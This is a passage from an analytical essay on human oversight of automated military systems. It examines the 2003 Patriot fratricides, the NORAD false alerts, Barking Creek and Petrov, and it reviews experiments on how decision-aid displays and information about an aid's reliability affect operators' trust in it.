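On paper, the rules kept American Patriot crews from firing at any aircraft, but the computer's classification largely determined which tracks counted as missiles. The rules therefore could not protect an aircraft that the computer misclassified as a missile, which happened in both shootdowns.

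The fullest public account of the first is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry. Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March, a Tornado with a pilot and navigator aboard was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, at nearly 18,000 feet, when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They got no reply to an IFF query and fired, killing both men instantly.

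The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat in Iraq.

One of the two failures of identification friend or foe (IFF) involved Mode 4, an encrypted exchange. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's was not. The board thought the most likely cause was a type of power failure that might give no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before engine start and the navigator had checked his switches, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission.

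All coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though a transponder without power would presumably not have responded in Mode 1 either.

The computer used the lack of an IFF reply as one reason to classify a track as a missile, so a crew that then treated the missing reply as confirmation was counting the same evidence twice.

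The crew had few other sources of information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. According to the Ministry of Defence, a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Accounts of how long the crew has to decide differ widely. The British board gives about one minute, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. Neither explains how the interval was measured, and the two intervals may start at different points. A crew could call a neighbouring battery within a minute, but in ten seconds it could do little more than accept or reject the system's label.

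The board also concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have taken courage, because if the symbol had been right, a missile would have been heading for their own radar.

The crew broke no rules. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board listed the transponder failure as one of eight contributory factors, alongside the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the doctrine of firing early. The longer list is more useful to anyone writing rules for firing, because some transponders will always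 fail in a large air campaign and the rules have to allow for it.

### Launchers on standby

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley reports that they left the computers in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby. The computers could still track and classify targets, but they could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

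| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch | Launch only if an operator approves |
| Automatic mode | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

The arrangement's weak point was the move from standby to ready. In semi-automatic mode, ordering the launchers to ready only prepares them to fire, because someone must still approve the shot, but in automatic mode the same order starts a launch if a track has already been classified as an incoming missile. The stopgap had moved the human decision from approving a target to changing the launchers' status, and the wording of the order did not reflect this.

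On 2 April 2003 two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened next, based on a summary that Central Command released twenty months later. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and judged that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made the operators at both batteries and the command centre more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

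In Hawley's account, the story ends differently. Electromagnetic interference between radars caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer running the battle from the command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare. Either he did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode, or he forgot under pressure what the order would do. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's onboard seeker searched for the non-existent missile and found White's jet instead.

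In *Machine Failing*, Ding gives a similar cause for the false track. When Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. If that happened near Karbala, the second battery's report did little to confirm the first, because the two radars had produced the error together.

The two versions agree that an order from the command centre led to the launch, but differ on whether the director intended a launch. Hawley had read inquiry documents and interviewed people at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, and his version explains how a policy meant to force a second look could produce a launch without one. But he published it fourteen years after the event, and the Post's account of the official summary contains nothing like it. Central Command's version, in which three sets of operators believed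 the missile was real, would also account for the launch.

The two accounts also seem to disagree about blame. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile after launch. Both could be true if senior officers rejected the recommendation. Hawley thought the reprimand undeserved because the board had judged with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

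### Permission from the Air Force

Patriot units already worked under the Air Force's operational control. After White's death the Air Force withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to authorise every shot. The controllers were outside the battery and had access to other information about the sky, so this rule at least did not depend on how Patriot classified a track.

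The rule left crews less time to intercept a missile. A ballistic missile falling at 1.5 kilometres a second (a round figure for illustration) covers 90 kilometres in a minute, so a crew that spends a minute obtaining permission may be too late to intercept it. Hawley judged that the rule in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop, so nobody learned how much harm the delay would have done. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

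The loss could have been serious, because Patriot had been doing its main job well. The Defense Science Board reports that crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. None of the nine caused damage or loss of life.

However, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days. Patriot destroyed two of those aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties, and a system that spares 99.995 per cent of friendly flights sounds superb. But with only nine real targets, the two errors made up 18 per cent of the eleven American engagements. (Ding gets a quarter of twelve by adding a third incident, in which an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him.)

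The case for automation is stronger in a saturation attack, when dozens of missiles arrive together and few friendly aircraft are nearby. Hawley supports a high level of automation in such an attack and warns that operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board likewise thought that the largely automatic protocol of 2003 suited heavy missile attacks, but no such attacks occurred.

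The right mode differs between wars and can change from day to day within one. Commanders need to choose the mode for the conditions they face, say who may change it, and make sure everyone who gives orders to the launchers knows which mode is in use.

### Where the fault lay

Hawley mostly blames the way the Army adopted automation. In his 2007 report, he calls it "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers automate what they can and expect the operators to do the rest, without finding out whether people can do it. With Patriot, the developers and the Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's known weakness in classifying tracks, and nobody tested whether they could.

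The Army's culture made this worse. Hawley, quoting the Army's classified inquiry, describes a doctrine of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". The Army admitted part of this within months, in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). It said officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

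The Defense Science Board also blames the poor performance of Mode 4, which many exercises had already revealed, and the weak links between Patriot and the other systems monitoring the airspace. To fix the automatic protocol, it recommends more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training.

Ding focuses on the role of contractors and procurement officials. His case is weak where he attributes Patriot's trouble with IFF to faulty technology from Raytheon, the main contractor, because the British board found that the battery's Mode 4 equipment was working and the Tornado's was broken. His better evidence is that testers had already seen Patriot misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army neither corrected the fault nor told crews about it in training.

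He also doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference with so little time and information. The British finding that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado weakens this argument, at least if the operators really had a minute.

The table sets out what several changes might have done, judging by the public accounts.

| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Working transponder | Would have prevented the shootdown | Probably no help if the track was a ghost |
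| Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Probably | No |
| Full communications with battalion headquarters | Probably | No; the centre shared the error |
| Semi-automatic mode | Doubtful | Yes, if the director meant only to prepare |
| Return route clear of Patriot's field of fire | Probably | Possibly |
| Air Force permission for each shot | Possibly | Possibly |

Semi-automatic mode, in which the crew must approve each launch, might have saved only one of the aircraft. The British summary describes a missile crew who saw a symbol, had time to decide and launched. People who trust the computer's label for a target and fear for their lives will approve a launch when prompted.

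The Defense Science Board recommended a protected route home for aircraft, where protection depends on an object's location rather than on how the computer classifies it. The British board found that the return procedures did not allow for the position of the Patriot batteries or the likely arcs of their missiles. An enemy missile that happens to fly along such a corridor also gets some protection.

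### What the law and the directive require

Hawley connects Patriot to an American law of the late 1980s. The law barred federal agencies from developing certain missile-defence control systems that could open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". His endnote calls it Public Law 100-108, probably a misprint for *Public Law 100-180*, a defence act dated 4 December 1987.

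The wording Hawley quotes applies only to "strategic defense in the boost or post-boost phase", meaning weapons that would hit long-range missiles soon after launch. Patriot is stationed near the target and intercepts short-range missiles on their way down. This wording therefore did not forbid Patriot's automatic mode, although Hawley describes systems like Patriot as working under a similar mandate. The law also did not specify what the human had to decide. An officer might approve each target, or might simply switch the system on when an attack begins.

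The Department of Defense issued a broader rule, Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The department reissued it in January 2023 and may have changed it again by late 2026. The word "appropriate" covers both a pilot who picks a single target and a crew who supervise an automatic defence against a salvo. Such flexibility is hard to avoid in a rule for so many weapons, but it means that knowing a weapon complies is little help in judging what a particular crew can do.

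Hawley has seen such language applied to air-defence systems, which had to operate under "positive human control". In his experience, nobody ever clearly defined the term, and developers and commanders would declare the requirement met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console.

### Does a poorly trained crew make the system automatic?

Hawley goes further and claims that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is effectively fully automated. If he is right, it matters much less than it seems whether the system needs the crew's approval to act or acts unless they stop it, because such a crew will approve whatever they would have failed to stop.

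The Tornado case fits Hawley's claim only if "inadequate" means inadequate for catching the machine's errors. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as "fully trained", and they had completed their training, but it had taught them to recognise generic threats and trust the system, not to spot false alarms. Training can therefore meet the official standard and still make people worse at supervising the machine.

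That reading risks being circular. If the only evidence of inadequate training is that a crew let an error through, the claim can never be disproved. Hawley partly concedes this when he admits he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise such systems.

The F/A-18 case fits less well. People had kept the launchers on standby until a person ordered them readied. If the launchers had already been ready, an unattended Patriot in automatic mode would have fired at the false track at once. By Hawley's own account, a human decision still controlled the launch, but the person making it misunderstood what he was deciding. Better training might have helped, or a rule that the batteries return to semi-automatic mode before anyone readies a launcher.

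Two shootdowns also don't show how often crews stopped the system from firing. The Defense Science Board estimates that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft during the war, and according to Ding, pilots complained that the radars frequently locked on to them. Nearly all of those encounters ended without a launch. The computer may have rarely classified the aircraft as missiles, or it may have done so often and the crews held their fire. If the crews often held their fire, they did far more than Hawley claims, but the published accounts do not count such cases.

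The Army has come closest to testing the claim in its trials of the software it wrote after the war. Hawley's 2007 report describes a test unit that completed its training events without reaching the required standard. During the trial, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley would predict this result, but the trial made no comparison. Testing the claim would require giving the same faulty tracks to a well-trained crew and to the system running in automatic mode with nobody at the console.

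Suppose testers include twenty friendly aircraft that the software misclassifies as missiles, and the unattended system fires at all twenty. A crew who also let all twenty shots go ahead add no protection, even if they are certified, while a crew who stop eight are a real but unreliable safeguard. Testers could use the same trial to find out whether more training raises the eight to fifteen, or whether ten seconds is too short for anyone. If it is too short, commanders who require a human decision will have to detect objects earlier, keep friendly aircraft out of the way, or accept that some missiles will get through.

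## Requiring confirmation from a second, independent source

A commander who can't make a machine's alarms reliable can forbid anyone to act on them until a second source confirms them. Agreement is weak evidence if both sources are prone to the same mistake, as the two Patriot batteries near Karbala may have been, so the second source must not share the first one's likely faults.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

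Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* uses the Defense Science Board's figures for Iraq, nine missile attacks among 41,000 coalition sorties, to show how hard it was for Patriot crews to pick out an enemy missile among so many friendly aircraft. Suppose a system detects all nine missiles but misreads one sortie in 1,000 as a missile. It will raise nine true alarms and 41 false ones, so only 18 per cent of its alarms will be correct, even though it identifies 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly.

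Now suppose that the crew may fire only if a second source agrees. This source also detects every missile, but it confirms one false alarm in 100. All nine true alarms pass, along with an average of 0.41 false ones, so an alarm that both sources support is right about 96 per cent of the time (9 ÷ 9.41). The second source is ten times as likely as the first to misread a friendly aircraft and would be a poor system on its own, but it helps because its errors are independent of the first source's.

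The error rates in this example are invented. One sortie can also produce several tracks, because a flight may appear on several radars, or vanish from a screen and come back under a new number. Each new track gives the software another chance to misidentify the aircraft.

The 96 per cent figure holds only if the two sources err independently. If a share *s* of the false alarms comes from something that causes both sources to err, the number of false alarms that pass is 41 × (*s* + 0.01 × (1 − *s*)).

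| Share of false alarms with a cause that fools both sources | False alarms that pass | Chance that a confirmed alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 96% |
| One in ten | 4.5 | 67% |
| Half | 20.7 | 30% |
| All | 41 | 18% |

In the "one in ten" row, removing every error that the second source makes by itself would raise the figure only from 67 to 69 per cent. A force in that position would do better to find out what its two sources have in common.

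Requiring agreement also makes crews reject some true alarms. The example does not show this because it assumes perfect detection. If each source independently detects 95 per cent of missiles, a crew relying on one source misses one in twenty, while a crew that needs both to agree misses about one in ten.

### Fighter Command and Barking Creek

RAF Fighter Command combined reports from several sources from the start of the Second World War. Its coastal radar stations faced out to sea and measured an aircraft's distance more accurately than its direction. Staff in the filter room compared reports from neighbouring stations, decided which ones described the same aircraft, and plotted its position where the measured distances intersected. Once an aircraft was inland, the Observer Corps followed it by sight and sound.

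Filtering gave a better estimate of an aircraft's position, but more radar reports could not establish whose aircraft it was, because no station had that information. The staff had to get it from other sources, such as the known movements of British aircraft and, later, IFF replies.

On 6 September 1939, three days into the war, the network raised a false alarm over Essex. The squadrons' record books show that the response began at 6.30 a.m. with an order to No. 151 Squadron to launch all twelve of its aircraft. This contradicts the usual account, summarised by Epoch Magazine, in which headquarters ordered six fighters to investigate but the local commander sent up all fourteen Hurricanes of 56 Squadron. In that account, radar detected the Hurricanes, controllers took them for more raiders, and more fighters took off. Since the first order went to a different squadron and called for all its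 aircraft, one commander's overreaction cannot explain the confusion.

Historians usually trace the alarm to a radar fault that made aircraft inland, behind the station, appear over the sea in front of it. If so, every squadron the controllers sent up to investigate made the raid look bigger and added to their evidence for it.

The last check was a pilot's eyesight. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Hawker Hurricane Mk I L1985, Wednesday 6 September 1939*, Adolph Malan, who led the Spitfires of 74 Squadron, was convinced that two of the Hurricanes were German Messerschmitt 109s and ordered an attack. Two of his pilots shot both down, killing Montague Hulton-Harrop, the first British fighter pilot to die in the war. Eyesight is not subject to a radar's electrical faults, but these pilots expected to see the enemy because controllers, acting on the same false alarm, had sent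 them to find Germans.

The RAF nicknamed the incident the Battle of Barking Creek. MiGFlug's *Barking Creek 1939*, an article by a company that sells flights in fighter jets, argues that the incident saved lives because it exposed weaknesses in radar, identification and reporting that the RAF largely fixed before the summer of 1940. It is more plausible that the RAF made these fixes than that this incident alone prompted them, since nine months of war gave Fighter Command many other reasons to improve.

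The improvement did not come at once. That December, Spitfires shot down RAF Hampden bombers near the Firth of Forth. Control Towers' *Friendly Fire over the Forth* describes how the bombers returned through sleet and rain and arrived well away from their intended coast, in an area where fighters were already preparing to intercept. Controllers needed someone to confirm what the plots were, and again relied on pilots judging shapes at speed in poor light.

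### Satellites and radars

By the late 1970s the United States watched for missiles with two kinds of sensors that relied on different physics. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's rocket motor, and minutes later ground radars tracked the missile itself. Both could give false readings, but seldom from the same cause. In 1960, for example, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and reported a missile attack, but a heat sensor would not have mistaken the Moon for a rocket motor.

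*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of two senators who investigated for the Armed Services Committee, is the fullest official account. Four command posts handled missile warnings: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, the Pentagon's command centre, and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and the radars watching for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four. NORAD also analysed the data from every sensor and sent its results to the other three. A duty officer at SAC could therefore check a NORAD warning of a submarine attack against data received directly from the sensors.

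Officers had regular practice at dismissing harmless signals. In 1979 the posts held 1,544 routine conferences about events such as stray heat sources and sensor adjustments, and another 78 about possible threats to North America.

On 9 November 1979 a simulated attack from a software test leaked into NORAD's live display and from there to the other posts. Its designers had meant it to look real, and at first it did. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained to President Carter how officers recognized that the attack was not real. Within a minute, staff at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the data coming directly from the sensors did not match NORAD's display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites showed no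 launches either.

Brown said it took less than six minutes to reach a firm conclusion. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from when the test data appeared. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, and the airborne command post meant for the president had taken off without him. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces a story that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told Robert Gates. In that account, a military aide woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski intended to call the president, the aide called again to say that the other warning systems had detected no launches.

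A faulty chip caused the false alarms of May and June 1980. To check that its lines were open, NORAD continually sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

On 3 June, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but within two minutes bomber crews had orders to start their engines. Later SAC's screens showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screens showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already hit. The Pacific airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, according to Hart and Goldwater.

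The officers had three reasons for disbelief: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts saw different attacks. They had the second and third reasons only because the chip's false data was so implausible. The November test data had shown a coherent mass raid, and apart from details that experienced officers might find odd, the only sign that it was false was that the sensors had detected nothing.

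### Having a second source without using it

The duty officers at SAC could see the sensor readings on the same boards as NORAD's false figures. In the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the absence of any sensor reading had made them suspect a false alarm from the start. They sent the crews to their bombers anyway, because they had been instructed to do so on any indication of attack. On 6 June, NORAD's engineers ran the computers as they had been on 3 June to find the fault. The fault recurred, the program NORAD had installed to catch a repeat missed it, and the duty officers sent the crews to their bombers again.

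After that, the instructions changed so that SAC would not raise its readiness until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or SAC received data directly from the sensors, according to the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper from July 1980.

The American arrangements of 1980 were looser than the rule that writers on nuclear strategy often describe, under which satellite and radar must agree. Hart and Goldwater call the pairing a "fundamental and critical design feature" and a cross-check on ambiguous data, but one type of sensor alone could satisfy SAC's new instruction. This seems reasonable for starting engines, since crews can switch them off again. An irreversible step needs stronger evidence, and Hart and Goldwater stress that senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions between starting engines and launching a nuclear attack.

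Even a reversible step by one force can affect others. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and go on alert themselves, which American officers would then detect. An unnamed official replied that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as America's. Such a cycle would resemble Barking Creek, because each side's reaction would confirm the other's alarm.

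Officials judged these events differently. Brown found the November incident reassuring, but in June he told Carter that the new failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He also worried that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had never been close to starting a nuclear war and that people had correctly recognized the machines' errors. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, was harsher, saying that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". The auditors blamed faulty procedures and the lack of software checks on outgoing warnings.

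The repairs fixed less than officials had claimed. In November 1979, Brown assured Carter that new limits on connecting the test computer had eliminated any chance of a recurrence. The following March, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in *False Events* (1980) that the computers at a new radar site, not yet in service, had treated a simulated target as real, and that NORAD had convened a conference about it. That same month, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), admitted that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the November fault, and that he did not know whether a person or a computer had caused it. NORAD, which had earlier been refused money for a separate test computer, now got a $16 million off-site test facility, which at least kept simulated attacks away from the live system. Years later, in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, GAO testified to Congress that false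 events were still occurring.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose criticisms the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officials blamed a 46-cent chip to avoid facing problems in the design. He also asks what would have happened if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test. On 15 March 1980, Soviet submarines launched four missiles in an exercise near the Kuril Islands, and one at first seemed as if it might reach the United States. If NORAD's test data had leaked that day, the sensors would have been detecting real missiles at the same time.

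If the 78 possibly threatening detections in 1979 came at random times, the chance that one began during a particular ten-minute false alarm was roughly 1 in 670. Most would have looked nothing like a mass attack, so a convincing coincidence was even less likely. But in a crisis both sides may be moving and testing their forces, so the events would no longer be independent, and officers would be more inclined to believe them.

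The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* suggests that low tension in November 1979 helped officers to doubt the warning. That may be so, but officers also correctly doubted a warning in June 1980, when the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and relations were much worse. Three or four successes are encouraging but far too few to show that the next crew would also recognize a false alarm.

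### Petrov's judgement

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported a handful of American missiles. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the system had mistaken reflected sunlight for engine flames. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. His job was to assess the warning and pass it on, and his superiors would still have had to decide what to do. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) therefore goes too far in crediting him with single-handedly stopping a retaliatory launch. His superiors would, however, have had only minutes to decide, with his report as their main evidence.

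Petrov had no second sensor to consult in time, because Soviet ground radars could not see missiles that had only just left the United States. According to the usual account, he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. This test of plausibility happened to give the right answer. It would have given the wrong one at NORAD in 1979, when the false data showed the kind of mass attack that American officers expected. At SAC on 3 June 1980, it would have led officers to dismiss the two missiles first displayed but believe the 200 that replaced them 18 seconds later.

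PBS also describes three other nuclear false alarms in which officers held back because satellites showed no attack. But in 1983 the satellites were wrong, so the American cases don't justify always relying on satellites to decide whether an alarm is real.

### When there is no time to ask

The time available to confirm an attack depends on the weapon. Hart and Goldwater put the flight time of a land-based missile from the Soviet Union at about 30 minutes. A missile from a submarine close to the coast could arrive much sooner and might destroy the radars and command posts needed to confirm the attack.

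On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* apparently describes this alarm. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, received a phone call reporting a launch off the Oregon coast and later told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

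A force short of time can act without the second source, wait and accept the loss of whatever the missile would hit, or use the wait to prepare. SAC tried the third option by starting engines. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, thought American planners had moved towards giving up confirmation. He believed that the option of launching while under attack, which entered war plans in the late 1970s, weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was really in progress.

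Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses quoted by Brookings, favours accepting more risk where only a machine is in danger. An uncrewed system can hold its fire or move closer for a better look, and if that proves to be a mistake, the force loses equipment. His argument applies poorly to a Patriot battery, because its crew would be in danger while they waited.

### Checking the gunner's sums

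Artillery crews usually have more time, and they can do the calculation twice. A fire-direction centre turns an observer's report of a target into settings for the gun, mainly direction and elevation. In the usual double check, a second soldier works out the settings separately, and the centre sends them to the gun only when the two results agree within a small margin.

The protection a second check gives depends on what the second soldier starts from. If the first soldier leaves the target's altitude blank and the program reads the blank as zero, a second computer given the same entry will produce the same wrong elevation. A soldier who starts from the observer's original message and a map will probably notice the missing figure.

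| Error | Second computer with the same data | Manual calculation from the original message | Gun's actual settings checked against the range's safety limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the program | Only if it runs a different program | Yes | Only if the shell would land outside the limits |
| Wrong grid reference typed in | No | Yes | Only if the shell would land outside the limits |
| Observer reports the wrong place | No | No, unless the map makes it look odd | Only if the shell would land outside the limits |
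| Crew sets the wrong elevation | No | No | Only if the shell would land outside the limits |

The safety limits are a crude check, since a shell can miss its target badly and still land inside them. But they can catch an error without anyone knowing how it arose. They also come from a different source, the map of the training area, so a mistake about the target does not affect them.

In March 2002, during an exercise at Fort Drum, New York, two howitzer shells landed about a mile and a half short and exploded near a tent where soldiers were eating breakfast, according to AccessWDUN's *Second soldier dies after artillery shell accident near mess tent*. The Los Angeles Times (2003) gives the final toll as two dead and 13 injured. The soldiers were about 200 yards from the edge of a 90-square-mile target area, according to the Associated Press's *Training accident kills one soldier, injures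 14 others* (2002).

These news reports do not establish a cause, so they do not show that a double check failed at Fort Drum or would have prevented the deaths. Comparing two calculations would have helped if the calculation was wrong, but not if the crew mis-set the gun or loaded the wrong propellant charge. Checking the gun's elevation against the lowest safe elevation for the intended charge could catch a bad calculation or a bad setting, but it would miss a wrong charge unless someone inspected what was loaded.

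### When the second source is silently out of order

The American officers could treat the lack of detections by their satellites and radars as evidence because they knew the equipment was working. The screen may look the same when a sensor has failed, but then the lack of detections is not evidence. In 2003, the Tornado sent no IFF reply, probably because its transponder had no power. IFF faults also played a part when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet in 2024.

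NORAD sent a constant string of zeros so that the posts receiving it could tell a quiet line from a broken one. If the zeros stopped, a post would know that it had lost contact. NORAD's mistake was to give the test message the same form as an attack warning, which meant that a single bad chip could turn one into the other. NORAD's own screen received its data by a different route and never showed the false missiles. This helped its staff reject the alarm, but it also kept them from seeing what they were sending to everyone else.

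The repairs addressed both weaknesses. The new test message had no field for the number of missiles, an alarm sounded at NORAD whenever a real warning went out, and a new display showed the staff what the other posts were receiving. All the posts also kept a voice line open at all times so that an officer who saw a strange reading could ask whether anyone else had it.

IFF is harder to monitor, because a transponder can pass its test on the ground and fail in flight. Controllers can query each returning aircraft well before it comes within range of friendly missiles. If an aircraft does not answer, they can warn the batteries and bring it home by another route.

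## Designing displays that let operators check the machine

An operator can use a second source to correct the machine only if he or she sees it in time and understands it. In November 1979, American officers could reject the simulated attack shown on NORAD's display because they could compare it with data directly from the sensors. An operator whose screen shows only the machine's conclusion can't make that comparison.

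### Evidence, classification or recommendation

A decision aid can show an operator the evidence, a classification based on it, or a recommended action. For an aircraft flying towards a ship, the three might look like this.

| Form of advice | On the screen | What the operator needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 7,000 feet and climbing, 380 knots, IFF reply in the mode airliners use, no answer by radio | Another sensor, or a second look |
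| Classification | "Assumed hostile" | The readings |
| Recommendation | "Engage" | The readings, the classification and the firing rules |

A display that classifies an aircraft saves the operator from weighing the sensor readings, and one that recommends a shot also saves them from applying the firing rules. But someone must decide in advance what threshold the software uses to call an aircraft hostile and, if it recommends shots, also how much risk to an airliner is acceptable to protect the ship. An operator who sees only "engage" can't tell whether the recommendation came from a faulty sensor, a bad threshold or the wrong rule.

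*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, distinguishes "command" displays, which give only an instruction, from "status" displays, which show the situation. It draws on the psychologists Andre and Wickens, who argued that people using a command display have to reason backwards from the response to the situation that would justify it. An officer told to fire at an aircraft must think of possible reasons for firing and then check each one while the aircraft approaches.

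Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, compared two kinds of decision aid in an aircraft-identification task. Some participants received status information about each aircraft, some a recommendation, some both, and some had no aid. Both kinds of aid helped when they were correct. When the aid was wrong, performance fell least among participants who had only status information.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, gave 18 people a targeting exercise in which they paired enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. One version of their automated aid only organised the information, and three others proposed decisions. The aid was right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other.

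People were faster with reliable advice than without help. When the 80 per cent aid was wrong, accuracy fell further with each of the three versions that proposed decisions than with the one that organised information. When the 60 per cent aid was wrong, accuracy fell with both kinds. Withholding the recommendation therefore limited the loss of accuracy only when the aid was fairly reliable. One reason may be that organised information can also be wrong, and someone who reasons carefully from a wrong distance will still choose the wrong unit.

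Even the better of these two aids failed one time in five, often enough to keep participants careful. The experiments support showing operators evidence, but a navy can't use them to estimate how many errors its crews would catch with an aid that seldom fails.

Evidence also takes time to read. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide could compare several readings, but a crew with ten seconds may have time only for a label. For such short deadlines, a designer might show the label beside the one or two readings that most strongly contradict it, such as "speed too low for a missile" beside "missile".

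### Telling users how often the aid is wrong

Skitka's experimenters warned students that their decision aid could fail but did not say how often or why. Later experiments tested whether more information would help.

In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed students pictures of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. When the experimenters explained why the aid might err, students trusted and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

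So an explanation can reduce algorithm aversion and increase overtrust at the same time. Knowing in general why an aid fails makes its failures seem excusable but doesn't help operators spot the next one. For that, they need to know the circumstances in which it fails. A warning that the software could mistake a descending aircraft for an anti-radiation missile would have given the crew that shot down the Tornado something specific to look for, unlike a general warning that it sometimes made mistakes.

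Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust in and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether it helps to tell users how reliable an aid is. They simulated an infantry device that uses equipment on a soldier's rifle to query a transponder on another soldier's helmet. A reply identifies the other soldier as a friend. If there is no reply, the device reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken. Twenty-four people used the simulated device at different levels of reliability, and the experimenters told half of them how reliable it was.

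The experimenters measured reliance by response bias, which is how ready a person is to call a target hostile, not how well they can tell hostile from friendly. A soldier should be readier to shoot at an "unknown" if the device seldom fails to recognise a friend. Participants who knew the device's reliability adjusted their response bias more appropriately than those who did not. However, participants' beliefs about its reliability did not correlate with how much they relied on it. Skitka's students showed a similar gap between belief and behaviour when they followed an aid they underrated.

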